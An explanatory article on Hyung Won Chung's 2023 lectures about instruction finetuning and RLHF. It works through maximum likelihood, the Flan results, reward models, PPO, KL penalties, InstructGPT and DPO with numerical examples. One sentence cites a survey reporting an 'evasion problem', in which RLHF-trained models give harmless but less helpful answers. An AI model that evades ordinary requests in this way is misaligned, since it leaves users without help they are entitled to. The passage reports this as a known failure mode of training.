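# Hyung Won Chung's 2023 lectures on instruction finetuning and RLHF

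## The lectures and the training steps they explain

In 2023 Hyung Won Chung, a language-model researcher, lectured on how developers turn a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions and gives people answers they like. Developers usually begin by training the model on example answers. Chung argued that this is a poor fit for questions with many good answers, because the training treats one written answer as the target. His alternative was to ask people which of two answers is better, learn a scoring rule from their choices, and train the model to score well under it. He suggested that learning the objective function (the quantity that training raises or lowers) this way might become the next paradigm in AI.

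### The two lectures

On 25 April 2023, Chung gave a guest lecture in New York University's course on natural language processing. NYU's *CSCI-GA.2590 Natural Language Processing, Spring 2023* (2023) lists the three paradigms the course would cover as supervised learning, pretraining followed by finetuning, and large language models. NYU's *Calendar* lists Chung's session as "Aligning language models (advanced)", with two parts called "Instruction tuning" and "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). It was the last teaching session before the project presentations. Two weeks earlier, Jason Wei, a frequent co-author of Chung's, had taught the class about scaling laws, emergent abilities and reasoning. The session in between covered the basics of alignment, including why language models need it.

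The other lecture is a talk on YouTube titled "Large Language Models (in 2023)". Its main written account is ChatTube's *Scaling and Advancements in Large Language Models (in 2023)*, a machine-made summary that gives neither the day nor the venue and puts Chung's points in words that are not his. That makes it decent evidence for which topics he covered and in what order, and weak evidence for how strongly he put any of them. NYU's outline is thinner still, since it names topics without arguments, and the calendar marks a recording of the session but no slides. So the argument about objectives is documented only for the YouTube talk. It seems a fair guess that the NYU students heard some version of it. (For a later session at Stanford there is a full transcript, Wei and Chung, in *Stanford CS25*.)

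Chung came to the subject from engineering. At Google Brain, he says, he worked on "whatever bottleneck stood in the way of further scaling". He helped build T5X, a system for training large models across many machines, and PaLM, one of Google's large language models. He then worked on Flan-PaLM and Flan-T5, which he and his colleagues finetuned on a large collection of tasks phrased as instructions. He later moved to OpenAI. IQ.wiki dates the move to February 2023, about twelve weeks before the NYU lecture, but a wiki timeline is weak evidence for a date. In July 2025 Wired reported, citing unnamed sources, that he and Wei were leaving OpenAI for Meta (The Decoder, *Meta hires two more leading OpenAI researchers for its superalignment team*, 2025; Gil, *Zuckerberg Isn’t Done Stealing OpenAI’s Crown Jewels*).

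### Half an hour on scale

Chung spent more than half of the YouTube talk on scale before he reached instruction finetuning, going by the time stamps in ChatTube's summary. He began by observing that some abilities appear only in language models above a certain size. He advised researchers to keep unlearning ideas that larger models have invalidated. This advice makes sense because a failed experiment shows only that a method doesn't work at that model size, and the same method may work on a model a hundred times larger.

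Chung then explained the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models. It represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers and lets the tokens in a sequence influence one another through dot products. Most of the computing is therefore matrix multiplication, and the engineering problem is to spread the matrices over many machines while keeping communication between them low.

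Chung used Einstein summation notation for this, and a small case shows why it helps. Multiplying a matrix A by a matrix B gives entries

C_ik = Σ_j A_ij B_jk

which the notation shortens to "ij, jk → ik". The index j is missing on the right because the multiplication sums over it. Now suppose A holds the data, one row per example, and B holds the model's weights. If engineers split i across machines, each machine works out the rows for its own examples. That is data parallelism, and during training the machines still have to pool their weight updates afterwards. If the engineers split k, each machine stores only some columns of the weights and computes the matching columns of the result, which is one form of model parallelism. Splitting j is costlier at the moment of multiplication, because each machine ends up with a partial sum and they all have to exchange numbers to finish a single entry.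 One can read the options off the letters.

A full-size training run is also too expensive to repeat casually, so developers rely on scaling laws, which are curves fitted to smaller runs that predict how a larger one will perform. According to ChatTube, Chung called scaling laws critical to pretraining and added that the engineering still leaves research to do on what happens after pretraining.

Chung probably saw all this as relevant to instruction finetuning. According to ChatTube's paraphrase, he studied reinforcement learning because he thought the standard training objective builds in a strong assumption and may not scale well to larger models. If that is right, the choice of objective matters more as engineers get better at scaling models.

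### Next-token prediction

The standard objective is easiest to see in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable.

In an invented example, a half-trained model given the words "The capital of France is" might assign a probability of 0.60 to "Paris", 0.25 to "a", 0.05 to "located" and 0.10 to all other tokens combined. The loss on this prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token. If the document continues with "Paris", the loss is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51. If it continues with "located", the loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.00, and the model receives a much larger correction. If an update raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.60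 to 0.70, the loss when "Paris" is the true next token falls to about 0.36.

For a whole text, the probability is the product of these steps:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Taking the negative logarithm turns the product of the token probabilities into a sum of token losses. Minimizing that sum is the same as maximizing the probability of the given text, which is why the method is called maximum likelihood. The loss is also called cross-entropy loss.

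Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people have written, so its average loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If "Paris" follows those five words in 60 percent of cases, the best forecast is 0.60. A model that moves to 0.99 will do worse on average, even though "Paris" is the right answer to the question those words suggest.

### Why a pretrained model is awkward to use

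About 28 minutes into the talk, Chung described the problems this causes. Pretrained models struggle to give a crisp answer to a specific question, and they often continue a harmful prompt as naturally as any other.

Suppose that a question such as "What is the capital of France?" appears a hundred times in the training text. An answer follows in 30 cases, another question follows in 50 because the source is a quiz sheet or a homework page, and some other remark follows in 20. (These counts are invented too, and the calculation treats each kind of continuation as a single outcome.) A model that gives the three continuations probabilities of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20 has an average loss of about 1.03. A more helpful model, which answers with probability 0.98 and leaves 0.01 for each alternative, has an average loss of about 3.23. So the training objective pushes the model away from the behavior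 a user would want, even when the data has no faults and the model knows the answer. Training on more text of the same kind would only make the model more confident in predicting another question after a quiz question.

Even when the model produces "Paris", it may keep generating text, because web pages rarely end after one word. A likely continuation is a paragraph about the Seine.

Users can work around some of this through prompt engineering, which means wording the prompt so that the text likely to follow it is what they want. Nearly all text resembling "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:" continues with an answer, and putting a couple of solved examples first helps further. The NYU class had a session on prompt engineering three weeks before Chung's visit. The technique works often enough to show that the knowledge was already in the model, but users have to guess what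 kind of document would contain what they want.

Next-token prediction doesn't teach a model to refuse harmful prompts. A request for dangerous instructions, read as the opening of a document, most naturally continues with the instructions, and the training objective doesn't penalize that continuation any more than it would a recipe. A clever prompt makes compliance more likely here, too. A Georgia Tech lecture on post-training separates what pretraining does and doesn't provide much as Chung did. It says pretraining supplies broad knowledge, fluent language, the ability to learn from examples in the prompt, and some reasoning, but not reliable instruction following, consistent helpfulness, refusal of harmful content, or factual grounding. The qualifiers "reliable" and "consistent" seem right, since a pretrained model can do most of these things some of the time.

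Training a model to refuse can lead to what *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes as an "evasion problem", in which models that have gone through typical RLHF tend to give harmless but less helpful answers.

### From pretraining to a trained policy

In the remedy Chung described, pretraining first teaches the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Instruction finetuning then trains it on pairs of instructions and target answers, still with the maximum-likelihood objective. Next, people judge which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, generates answers to prompts, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it toward answers that the reward model scores highly.

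Chung was explaining an established recipe. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it said it had used RLHF with the same methods as InstructGPT, its earlier instruction-following model, except for slight differences in data collection (quoted in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Instructors still teach the steps in this order. A Stanford course on reinforcement learning (2025) uses Chung's Flan-T5 to illustrate instruction finetuning, and a Stanford lecture on natural language processing (2026) goes from instruction finetuning to RLHF and then to InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

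One practical reason to finetune on examples before any trial and error is that a reward model can only score the answers the policy produces, and a raw pretrained model might respond to a question with five more questions. Example answers get the model to the point where some of its attempts are worth comparing. *A Survey of Large Language Models* describes their role in roughly this way, as making the model perform the desired behavior initially. In slides for his RLHF course, Nathan Lambert likewise calls supervised finetuning a foundation that developers still need for the best performance. On this account, human comparisons add to instruction finetuning rather than replace it.

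The sharpest break in the training sequence comes with the reward model, when developers change the objective itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes the usual training of language models as behavior cloning, the reinforcement-learning name for imitating an expert's demonstrated actions. The "expert" is whoever wrote the web page in pretraining and whoever wrote the example answer in instruction finetuning. The data are very different, which makes the finetuned model far easier to use, but both stages train the model to make a given text probable. Lambert's slides describe the reward model's signal as feedback on the whole response that compares better and worse answers, whereas maximum likelihood adds up losses one token at a time.

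Whether developers need that swap depends on what they think is wrong with imitation. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists two problems with supervised finetuning: the example data can be uneven in quality and diversity, and the resulting models often fail to capture subtler human preferences. A developer could fix uneven data by paying for better answers. Chung criticized the objective, and his criticism would apply even if every example answer were excellent.

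## Instruction finetuning and the problem of a single correct answer

Chung was criticizing a method he had helped make work. In October 2022, six months before the NYU lecture, he and his colleagues published *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, the paper behind Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM, and the results were good.

### Turning tasks into instructions

Researchers used to build a separate system for each language task. A model that judged grammar produced a yes-or-no label, and a model that compared sentences produced a number. Instruction finetuning puts every task into the same form, with text as both input and output. Gulcehre's *Human-AI Alignment*, a slide deck from the Swiss university EPFL, gives two examples. A prompt asking whether the sentence "The course is jumping well" is acceptable has the target "It is not acceptable". A prompt asking how similar two sentences about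 a grazing rhino are, on a scale of 1 to 5, has the target "3.8". One model can train on both, and a user can then give it an unfamiliar task by describing the task.

For a prompt x and a target answer with tokens y₁, …, y_T, the loss is

L = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

Instruction finetuning applies the pretraining loss to different text. Chen and Arora (2024) point out in *Instruction Tuning* that developers can sum this loss over the answer alone or over both the prompt and the answer. At each step, the model predicts the next token from the target's earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones.

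Suppose the model gives the four words of "It is not acceptable" probabilities of 0.50, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.80, treating each word as one token. The whole target then has a probability of 0.144, and the loss is about 1.94. Suppose also that most of the remaining probability for the first word is on "No", which could begin an equally good answer, "No, it isn't". Probabilities must sum to 1, so an update that makes "It" more likely usually makes "No" less likely. For a grammar question this hardly matters, since the model still ends up with a correct answer.

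### The Flan results

Chung and his colleagues trained their models on 1,836 tasks. *The Flan Collection* (2023) describes the data as a merger of the most popular earlier public collections, with new templates and a mix of prompt styles. The additions include reasoning, dialogue and program-writing tasks, according to *JsonTuning* (2023). The models ranged from T5 with 80 million parameters (adjustable weights) to PaLM with 540 billion. The team tested them on tasks kept out of training, including MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects) and 23 hard tasks from the BIG-Bench benchmark.

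On an average scaled so that random guessing scores about zero, finetuning raised PaLM's score by 15.5 points at 8 billion parameters, 10.4 at 62 billion and 9.4 at 540 billion. The largest model gained the fewest points but had less room to improve, and finetuning removed a slightly larger share of its remaining errors than of the smallest model's (about 18 percent against 17). Among the T5 models, the benefit grew with size. In *Prompting, Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a lecture in Stanford's CS224N, Mu (2023) encouraged students without many chips by telling them that the 80-million-parameter model did about as well after finetuning as the 11-billion-parameter model did without it. Both scored close to the level of guessing, however, which makes the comparison less encouraging.

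Finetuning the largest PaLM took only about 0.2 percent of the computing used for pretraining, or roughly 37 hours on 512 of Google's TPU chips.

Most of the improvement came from the first 282 tasks, and increasing the number to 1,836 added little. Chung and his colleagues suggested that the later tasks may not have been different enough from the earlier ones, or that finetuning may mostly teach a model to express what it already knows, which shouldn't take thousands of tasks. Chung repeated the point about diminishing returns to his YouTube audience, according to ChatTube.

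These results don't count much against his later objection. A multiple-choice question has one right letter, so a benchmark made of such questions can't reveal a problem with prompts that have many good answers. On 190 open-ended prompts, human raters preferred Flan-PaLM's answers to PaLM's 79 percent of the time. But PaLM was only pretrained, which makes it a weak baseline, and the result leaves open whether another training objective would have done better.

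### One target for each prompt

In ChatTube's paraphrase, Chung objected that correct behavior gets harder to formalize as requests get more open-ended, until it is unclear what the single correct answer would be. Maximum likelihood may then not be expressive enough to teach the behavior.

The summary includes none of Chung's examples. Gulcehre's slides make the same argument with an exercise in which students try to name the single correct answer to each of four prompts. Gulcehre doesn't credit Chung for the exercise, and the resemblance alone isn't enough to tell who devised it. The first prompt is "2 + 3", and the answer is 5. The second is an English sentence to translate into Korean. The slides give one translation, though a Korean speaker could drop the pronoun or choose a politer verb ending. The third asks for a letter from Santa gently telling a five-year-old that Santa isn't real,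 and the slides show only a thinking-face emoji in place of a target answer. The last asks for logistic regression, a standard statistical method, in Python. One programmer might write a class and another three short functions, and both programs could work.

Gulcehre calls this kind of training behavior cloning, and adds that the student can't do better than the expert it imitates. The expert's actions, which for a language model are tokens or whole answers, aren't scored for how well they turned out. If the expert solved a programming task with a class, the training data don't show that three functions would also have been fine, or that a program with a bug would not.

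Chung probably wasn't the first to raise this problem. Mu asked Stanford's CS224N class to imagine a story about a dog and her pet grasshopper. If developers collect only one or two such stories, Mu said, the objective favors putting all of the model's probability on the ways those writers happened to tell it. The class ran in the winter quarter, which ends in March, so Mu most likely spoke before Chung's NYU lecture on 25 April. Goldberg (2023) made the same "diversity argument" in a blog-style post, *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, which readers were commenting on by 22 April. The idea seems to have been familiar to language-model researchers that spring.

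Goldberg was not persuaded by it. He wrote that supervised training seems to work very well in practice, while reinforcement learning is hard to get right. He was persuaded by a different argument, from a talk by OpenAI's John Schulman. Schulman argued that when an example answer contains a fact the model hasn't learned, training on that answer teaches the model to state facts it hasn't learned. This would be a problem even for questions with exactly one right answer, where Chung's objection doesn't apply. One commenter replied that in the InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, the supervised models made things up less often than the ones trained with RLHF.

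An older complaint is easy to confuse with Chung's. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) noted that maximum likelihood does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones. Mu illustrates this with the sentence "Avatar is a fantasy TV show". If a model gives "fantasy" a probability of 0.40, the loss on that word is about 0.92, whether the other 0.60 is on "adventure", which would also be true, or on "musical", which would be false. So besides penalizing good alternatives, the objective can fail to penalize false words more than true ones.

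### Likelihood against quality in a small example

Suppose a prompt has two good answers, A and B, and one bad answer, C. The people who write example answers choose A half the time, B half the time, and never C. The table compares two imperfect models, Q and R, with a perfect copy of the writers.

| Model | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Cross-entropy loss | Share of acceptable answers |
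|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.31 | 99% |
| R | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 70% |
| Perfect copy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 100% |

A user would much prefer Q, but R has a much higher likelihood because half of the examples are B, and Q's loss on each of them is −ln 0.01, or about 4.61. To match R's likelihood, Q's probabilities would have to change to about 0.845 for A and 0.145 for B. The user wouldn't benefit from that change, because Q gives a good answer 99 percent of the time either way.

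The perfect copy shows that "it treats one answer as correct" overstates what the method does. Each training pair has one target, but the objective applies to the whole data set, so maximum likelihood can represent many good answers. It also discourages the bad one. If further training moved R to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, its loss would fall to about 0.80 and its share of acceptable answers would rise to 90 percent. The conflict arises only when something stops the model from matching the writers exactly, so that it has to accept more of one kind of misfit to reduce another.

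A model has to answer real prompts it never saw in training. It may have learned roughly what Santa letters look like without being able to tell the tactful ones from the hurtful ones. The example data may also contain some weak answers. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) notes that maximum likelihood encourages a model to give some probability to every answer in the data, including the poor ones.

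Always taking R's most probable answer would give A or B in this three-answer case, but the method can fail when there are many possible answers. If R spread its 0.70 evenly over a thousand good letters, each would have a probability of 0.0007, and a single stock bad letter at 0.30 would be the most probable answer.

### What theory says about learning from correct answers

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study this problem formally in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*. They give each question a set of acceptable answers and score a model by how often its answer falls in the set, with no extra credit for copying the demonstrator's habits. They argue that giving an acceptable answer is the right goal for most uses of language models, since any complete solution to a competition problem wins the medal, whatever its wording or punctuation.

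Whether maximum likelihood reaches that goal depends on which part of the situation is simple. Suppose first that the demonstrator is always right and follows one of a limited number of possible policies, |Π| of them, all known to the learner. After m examples, the error rate of the maximum-likelihood model is at most

6 log(2|Π|/δ) / m

except with probability δ. For a million possible policies, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1 percent. No method can do much better in general, so in this case imitation is fine, however many good answers there are.

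Joshi and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can fail when only the standard of correctness is simple and the people writing answers may choose among the correct ones in any way. In their first example, every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. A strict standard accepts only 0, and a lax standard accepts both. The strict standard is the true one, so every answer in the data is 0. But these answers also fit the lax standard, so no number of them can rule it out. A maximum-likelihood solution can therefore answer 1 on a question that wasn't in the data, whereas a cautious learner would answer 0 because it is correct under both standards.

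Goldberg had made an informal version of this argument two years earlier. Demonstrations provide only positive feedback, so a learner that can't try an answer and be told it is wrong may keep a mistaken idea indefinitely.

Joshi and colleagues prove that a natural repair can also fail, even with one question and unlimited data. The repair is to simplify the model by having it choose a standard and then spread its probability evenly over the answers that standard accepts. For example, a question might have 200 possible answers, of which the true standard accepts 101 and a false one accepts 100, with a single answer in common. The demonstrator always gives the common answer. That answer has probability 1/100 under the false standard and 1/101 under the true one, so maximum likelihood selects the false standard. The resulting model is right 1 percent of the time.

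These are constructed worst cases, and they don't show that finetuned language models behave this way. Joshi and colleagues suggest only that matching the writers may not be achievable in practice. Real finetuning may be closer to the favorable case, because a pretrained model has already learned a lot about how people write.

Their alternative method learns from the same demonstrations. It starts with a list of candidate standards, each with a weight of 1, and answers each question with the answer that meets standards with the most total weight. It then drops every standard that the demonstrator's answer fails, and doubles the weight of each remaining standard that its own answer fails. With a million candidates and a demonstrator who is always right, the method makes fewer than 20 mistakes, even though nobody tells it which answers were mistakes.

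Chung argues that human comparisons are needed because maximum likelihood has a fault. The theory supports his claim about the fault, but it also shows that a learner can sometimes avoid it using only good example answers. This method is impractical for now because a direct implementation must track every candidate standard, and the number of standards grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the model that represents them.

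### A thousand careful examples

A more practical reply to Chung came in May 2023, a few weeks after the NYU lecture. *LIMA* (2023) describes Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model finetuned with the ordinary supervised loss on 1,000 prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning or a model of human preferences. Judges rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65 percent.

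LIMA explained this with the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people. This is close to the second explanation Chung and his colleagues had given for the plateau at 282 tasks.

The choice of data may matter as much as the amount. The prompts were diverse, but the answers all followed one style, that of a helpful assistant. In the small example above, this means asking every writer for A. Q's loss then drops to about 0.02 while R's stays at 1.05, so likelihood now favors the model that users would prefer. A developer can therefore remove much of the conflict by editing the data, without changing the objective. Someone still has to decide that A is the style to teach, and making that decision is most of the work for a prompt like the letter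 from Santa.

Later tests suggest that style is only part of what finetuning teaches. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares models finetuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models finetuned on 1,000 examples of a specific skill, such as school mathematics or answering questions that take several steps. The models finetuned on a skill did far better at that skill. Yet when GPT-4o compared the mathematics answers side by side, it chose the LIMA-style model's answers more often, even though many of them were wrong. This should lower confidence in LIMA's own scores, which also came from side-by-side preferences.

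Developers now use an approach between those of Flan and LIMA. According to University of Washington slides from 2026, they train on large mixes of chat data and data for particular skills, and adding more data won't help unless it is diverse.

Narrow example data also causes a problem later if developers go on to train the model by trial and error. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) shows that behavior cloning can overfit to the actions it has seen. If a developer collects just two answers from writers who split evenly between A and B, there is a 50 percent chance that both are the same. If they are, a model that fits them exactly will never produce the other answer, so trial and error can't reward it. The paper proposes training the policy to reflect uncertainty about what the demonstrator might have done, which keeps its actions more varied where examples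 are scarce. In robotics experiments, this made later reinforcement learning more effective without making the starting policy worse. The problem is probably milder in language models, which give every token some probability, but an answer that appears once in a million attempts is not much easier to reward than one that never appears.

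## How RLHF turns human comparisons into an objective

RLHF relies on people finding it easier to compare answers to an open-ended prompt than to write a good answer themselves. Someone who couldn't write a good letter from Santa may still be able to tell which of two drafts is kinder. In *Alignment and RL for LLMs*, Gulcehre and Cevher contrast the letter with the prompt "2 + 3". Choosing between the answers 5 and 4 isn't much use, since a developer could write down the right one.

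The same is true outside language. Researchers first developed RLHF for simulated robots and Atari games, and *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, from RLHF Book, uses the example of choosing between two backflips. Most people could pick the better one, though few could write a formula for a good backflip.

If developers asked for marks out of ten instead, two people who agree on the better letter might give it a 6 and a 9. According to slides from PEARLS Lab, people also can't always explain why they prefer something, and a second answer gives them something to judge against.

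### From choices to scores

To learn from these choices, developers need a formula that connects them to scores. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward model's score, or reward. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the formula gives a 0.73 probability that a person will prefer A. The loss, again a negative logarithm, is about 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B.

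Widening the gap between the rewards to 2 would cut the first loss to 0.13 but raise the second to 2.13. If 73 of 100 people prefer A, the average loss is lowest when the gap is about 1. A more even split produces a smaller gap. The absolute level of the rewards has no effect, since rewards of 102 and 101 predict the same choices as 2 and 1.

The reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. It outputs one number for the whole answer instead of a probability for each possible next token. Lambert notes in *Lecture 2* that developers typically train it for only one pass over the comparisons to avoid overfitting. Once trained, it can score answers that nobody has compared, which matters because the next stage produces many of them.

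### Training the policy

After the reward model scores an answer from the policy, the algorithm makes the answer's tokens more probable if the score is higher than expected for that prompt, and less probable if it is lower. The cycle then repeats with new prompts and answers.

Ahn (2026), in *RLHF*, a lecture at Inha University, compares this with instruction finetuning. Both methods adjust the log-probability of a text, but instruction finetuning always pushes it up. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the text is the policy's own answer y to a prompt x, and the adjustment follows

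(r(x, y) − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

where π is the policy, ∇ gives the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability fastest, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward for that prompt. A reward of 5 looks good until one learns that the average is 10, and subtracting the baseline turns it into a push downward. The updates are still noisy, because one score for a whole answer doesn't identify which words earned it.

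PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, reduces this noise with a second model that predicts the final reward from a partly written answer. PPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. Suppose the limit is 20 percent and the policy sampled a token with probability 0.20. If the token turned out better than expected, PPO stops pushing its probability up once it reaches 0.24. Without such a limit, a large update could ruin the policy, and developers couldn't safely reuse a batch for several updates.

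Many small steps can still take the policy a long way from where it began. Developers therefore include a KL penalty, which measures the distance from the starting model, π_ref. The full objective is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. For each prompt, KL is the sum over all answers of π(y | x) × ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), which is zero when the policy π and the reference model π_ref assign the same probabilities. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. Developers include this penalty because the reward model's scores are less reliable on answers unlike the ones people compared.

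### The three-answer example with rewards

Model R, from the earlier example, gave good answers A and B a probability of 0.35 each and bad answer C a probability of 0.30. Suppose a reward model gives them rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The policy that maximizes the objective is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The exponential is e² (about 7.39) for A and B, and 1 for C. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives weights of 2.59, 2.59 and 0.30. After division by their sum, A and B have probabilities of about 0.473 each and C has about 0.055. The bad answer has gone from 30 percent to about 5 percent, and nobody had to choose between A and B.

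With these rewards, a model's average reward equals the share of its answers that are acceptable. On reward alone, model Q (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) beats R by 0.99 to 0.70. A user would also rank Q above R, while likelihood ranks R above Q. But the KL penalty changes this comparison.

| Policy | Average reward | KL from R | Objective at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, unchanged | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| The optimum | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.85 |
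| Half A, half B | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Q | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

Removing the last 5 percent of bad answers adds more penalty than reward. Q scores even lower than R because it has almost stopped producing B, and the penalty applies to dropping good answers as well as bad ones. The penalized objective therefore brings back some of the pull toward imitation, but now toward imitating the starting model instead of the human writers. At β = 0.1, Q would score 0.90, well above R.

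A very small β causes a different problem by magnifying noise in the comparisons. If noise gave A a reward of 1.01 and B 1.00, the optimum at β = 0.5 would favor A by only 2 percent. At β = 0.001, it would favor A by a factor of about 22,000, and the policy would almost never produce B. *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, a 2025 ICML paper, criticizes the standard objective for encouraging degenerate solutions like this, in which the policy always gives the same answer. It proposes treating comparisons as evidence about a target distribution of answers, and one of its three replacement objectives is a form of maximum likelihood.

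### An objective with learned parameters

According to ChatTube's summary, Chung's central idea is that the objective itself can be learned. Researchers choose maximum likelihood before training begins, and its formula stays the same whether the model is doing arithmetic or writing a letter from Santa. A reward model is also an objective, but human choices determine the values of its parameters, which often number in the billions. Ahn's slides likewise describe the reward as a learnable objective function.

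RLHF also differs from most earlier reinforcement learning because it learns the reward from human preferences. Lambert calls this ability the key difference in RLHF. In a standard exercise that Ahn describes, by contrast, a program balances a pole on a moving cart and earns one point for every step the pole stays upright, a rule that the designer fixed.

The learned objective in RLHF still depends on a fixed one, because developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood. Lambert derives the reward model's loss by maximizing the log-likelihood of people's choices, and points out that the result is ordinary binary cross-entropy.

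The reward model predicts rewards instead of probabilities. Unlike probabilities, rewards don't have to sum to 1, so A and B can both score 1 or both score 10. This seems a better explanation of why a reward model suits open-ended prompts than the fact that it has learned parameters.

It also has its own inductive bias, since the Bradley-Terry model assumes that every answer has a place on a single scale. PEARLS Lab's slides note that human preferences can be circular. Suppose two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If the data contains equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting rewards are all equal, so the reward model predicts an even split for each pair and misses the two-thirds majority.

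### What InstructGPT showed

OpenAI had tried the whole procedure about a year before Chung's NYU lecture. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, which had only been pretrained, and produced the InstructGPT models. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for one set of about 13,000 prompts and ranked answers for another set of 33,000. The PPO stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

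Each ranking covered between four and nine answers, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. When the team shuffled all the comparisons, the reward model overfit in a single pass over the data, so they put all comparisons from the same prompt in one batch. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for the largest policy, partly because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

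Labelers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers chose InstructGPT's answer 85 percent of the time. The share fell to 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included text to help it follow instructions. Labelers who hadn't produced any of the training data had similar preferences.

GPT-3 is a weak baseline for Chung's purposes, for the same reason that PaLM was in the Flan tests. A better baseline is the 175-billion-parameter model that Ouyang and colleagues trained only on example answers. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to that model's about 73 percent of the time. This is decent evidence that comparisons add something, though the test didn't isolate their effect. InstructGPT had also received more human data, and its final training run used about 12 times as much computing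 as the supervised run (still under 2 percent of what GPT-3's pretraining took).

The team also finetuned GPT-3 on FLAN, an earlier collection of the kind Chung worked on. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to this model's 78 percent of the time. But the FLAN model also won only about 30 percent of the time against the supervised baseline, which has the same training objective, so much of the gap must come from the data. Classification and question answering made up only about 18 percent of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57 percent.

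A detail from the supervised stage supports Chung more directly. The loss on held-out example answers stopped improving after one pass through the data, but the team continued for 16 passes because more training improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. So likelihood and quality diverged in a real model, much as they do for Q and R.

RLHF had a cost as well. The first PPO models did worse than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP (two tests of reading comprehension), on HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and on translation from French to English. Raising the KL penalty lowered the reward and never fully repaired SQuAD and DROP. Ouyang and colleagues had more success when they added a third term to the objective:

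γ · E[log π(x)], with x drawn from the pretraining text

The term weighted by γ is next-token prediction. Adding it raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's and reduced the other performance drops without eliminating them. OpenAI trained the version it called InstructGPT on both a learned objective and this fixed one, which is evidence against reading Chung's idea as learned objectives simply replacing fixed ones.

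The learned reward reflected the preferences of a particular group of people. The labelers were contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and two labelers agreed on about 73 percent of comparisons. To test how well the reward models predicted the choices of new labelers, the team split the labelers into five groups and trained models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the fifth group's choices with about 70 percent accuracy, compared with 72 percent for the groups they had trained on. The drop was small, but all the groups had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions.

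Those instructions also changed during the project. Labelers put helpfulness first in training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the training objective differed slightly from the standard the team used to judge the models.

### Comparisons without a separate reward model

A 2023 Stanford paper introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Jang (2024) describes DPO as merging RLHF's two stages into one optimization problem whose best policy is equivalent to RLHF's.

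The method works by solving the formula for the optimum, given above, for the reward:

r(y) = β ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. In the three-answer example, A's probability rose from 0.35 to 0.473, which gives 0.5 × ln(0.473/0.35), or 0.15. C's fell from 0.30 to 0.055, which gives −0.85. The difference is 1, the same as the gap between their rewards. The reward differences that a reward model would provide can therefore be computed from the change in the policy's probabilities.

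DPO puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

L = −ln σ( β ln[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β ln[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] )

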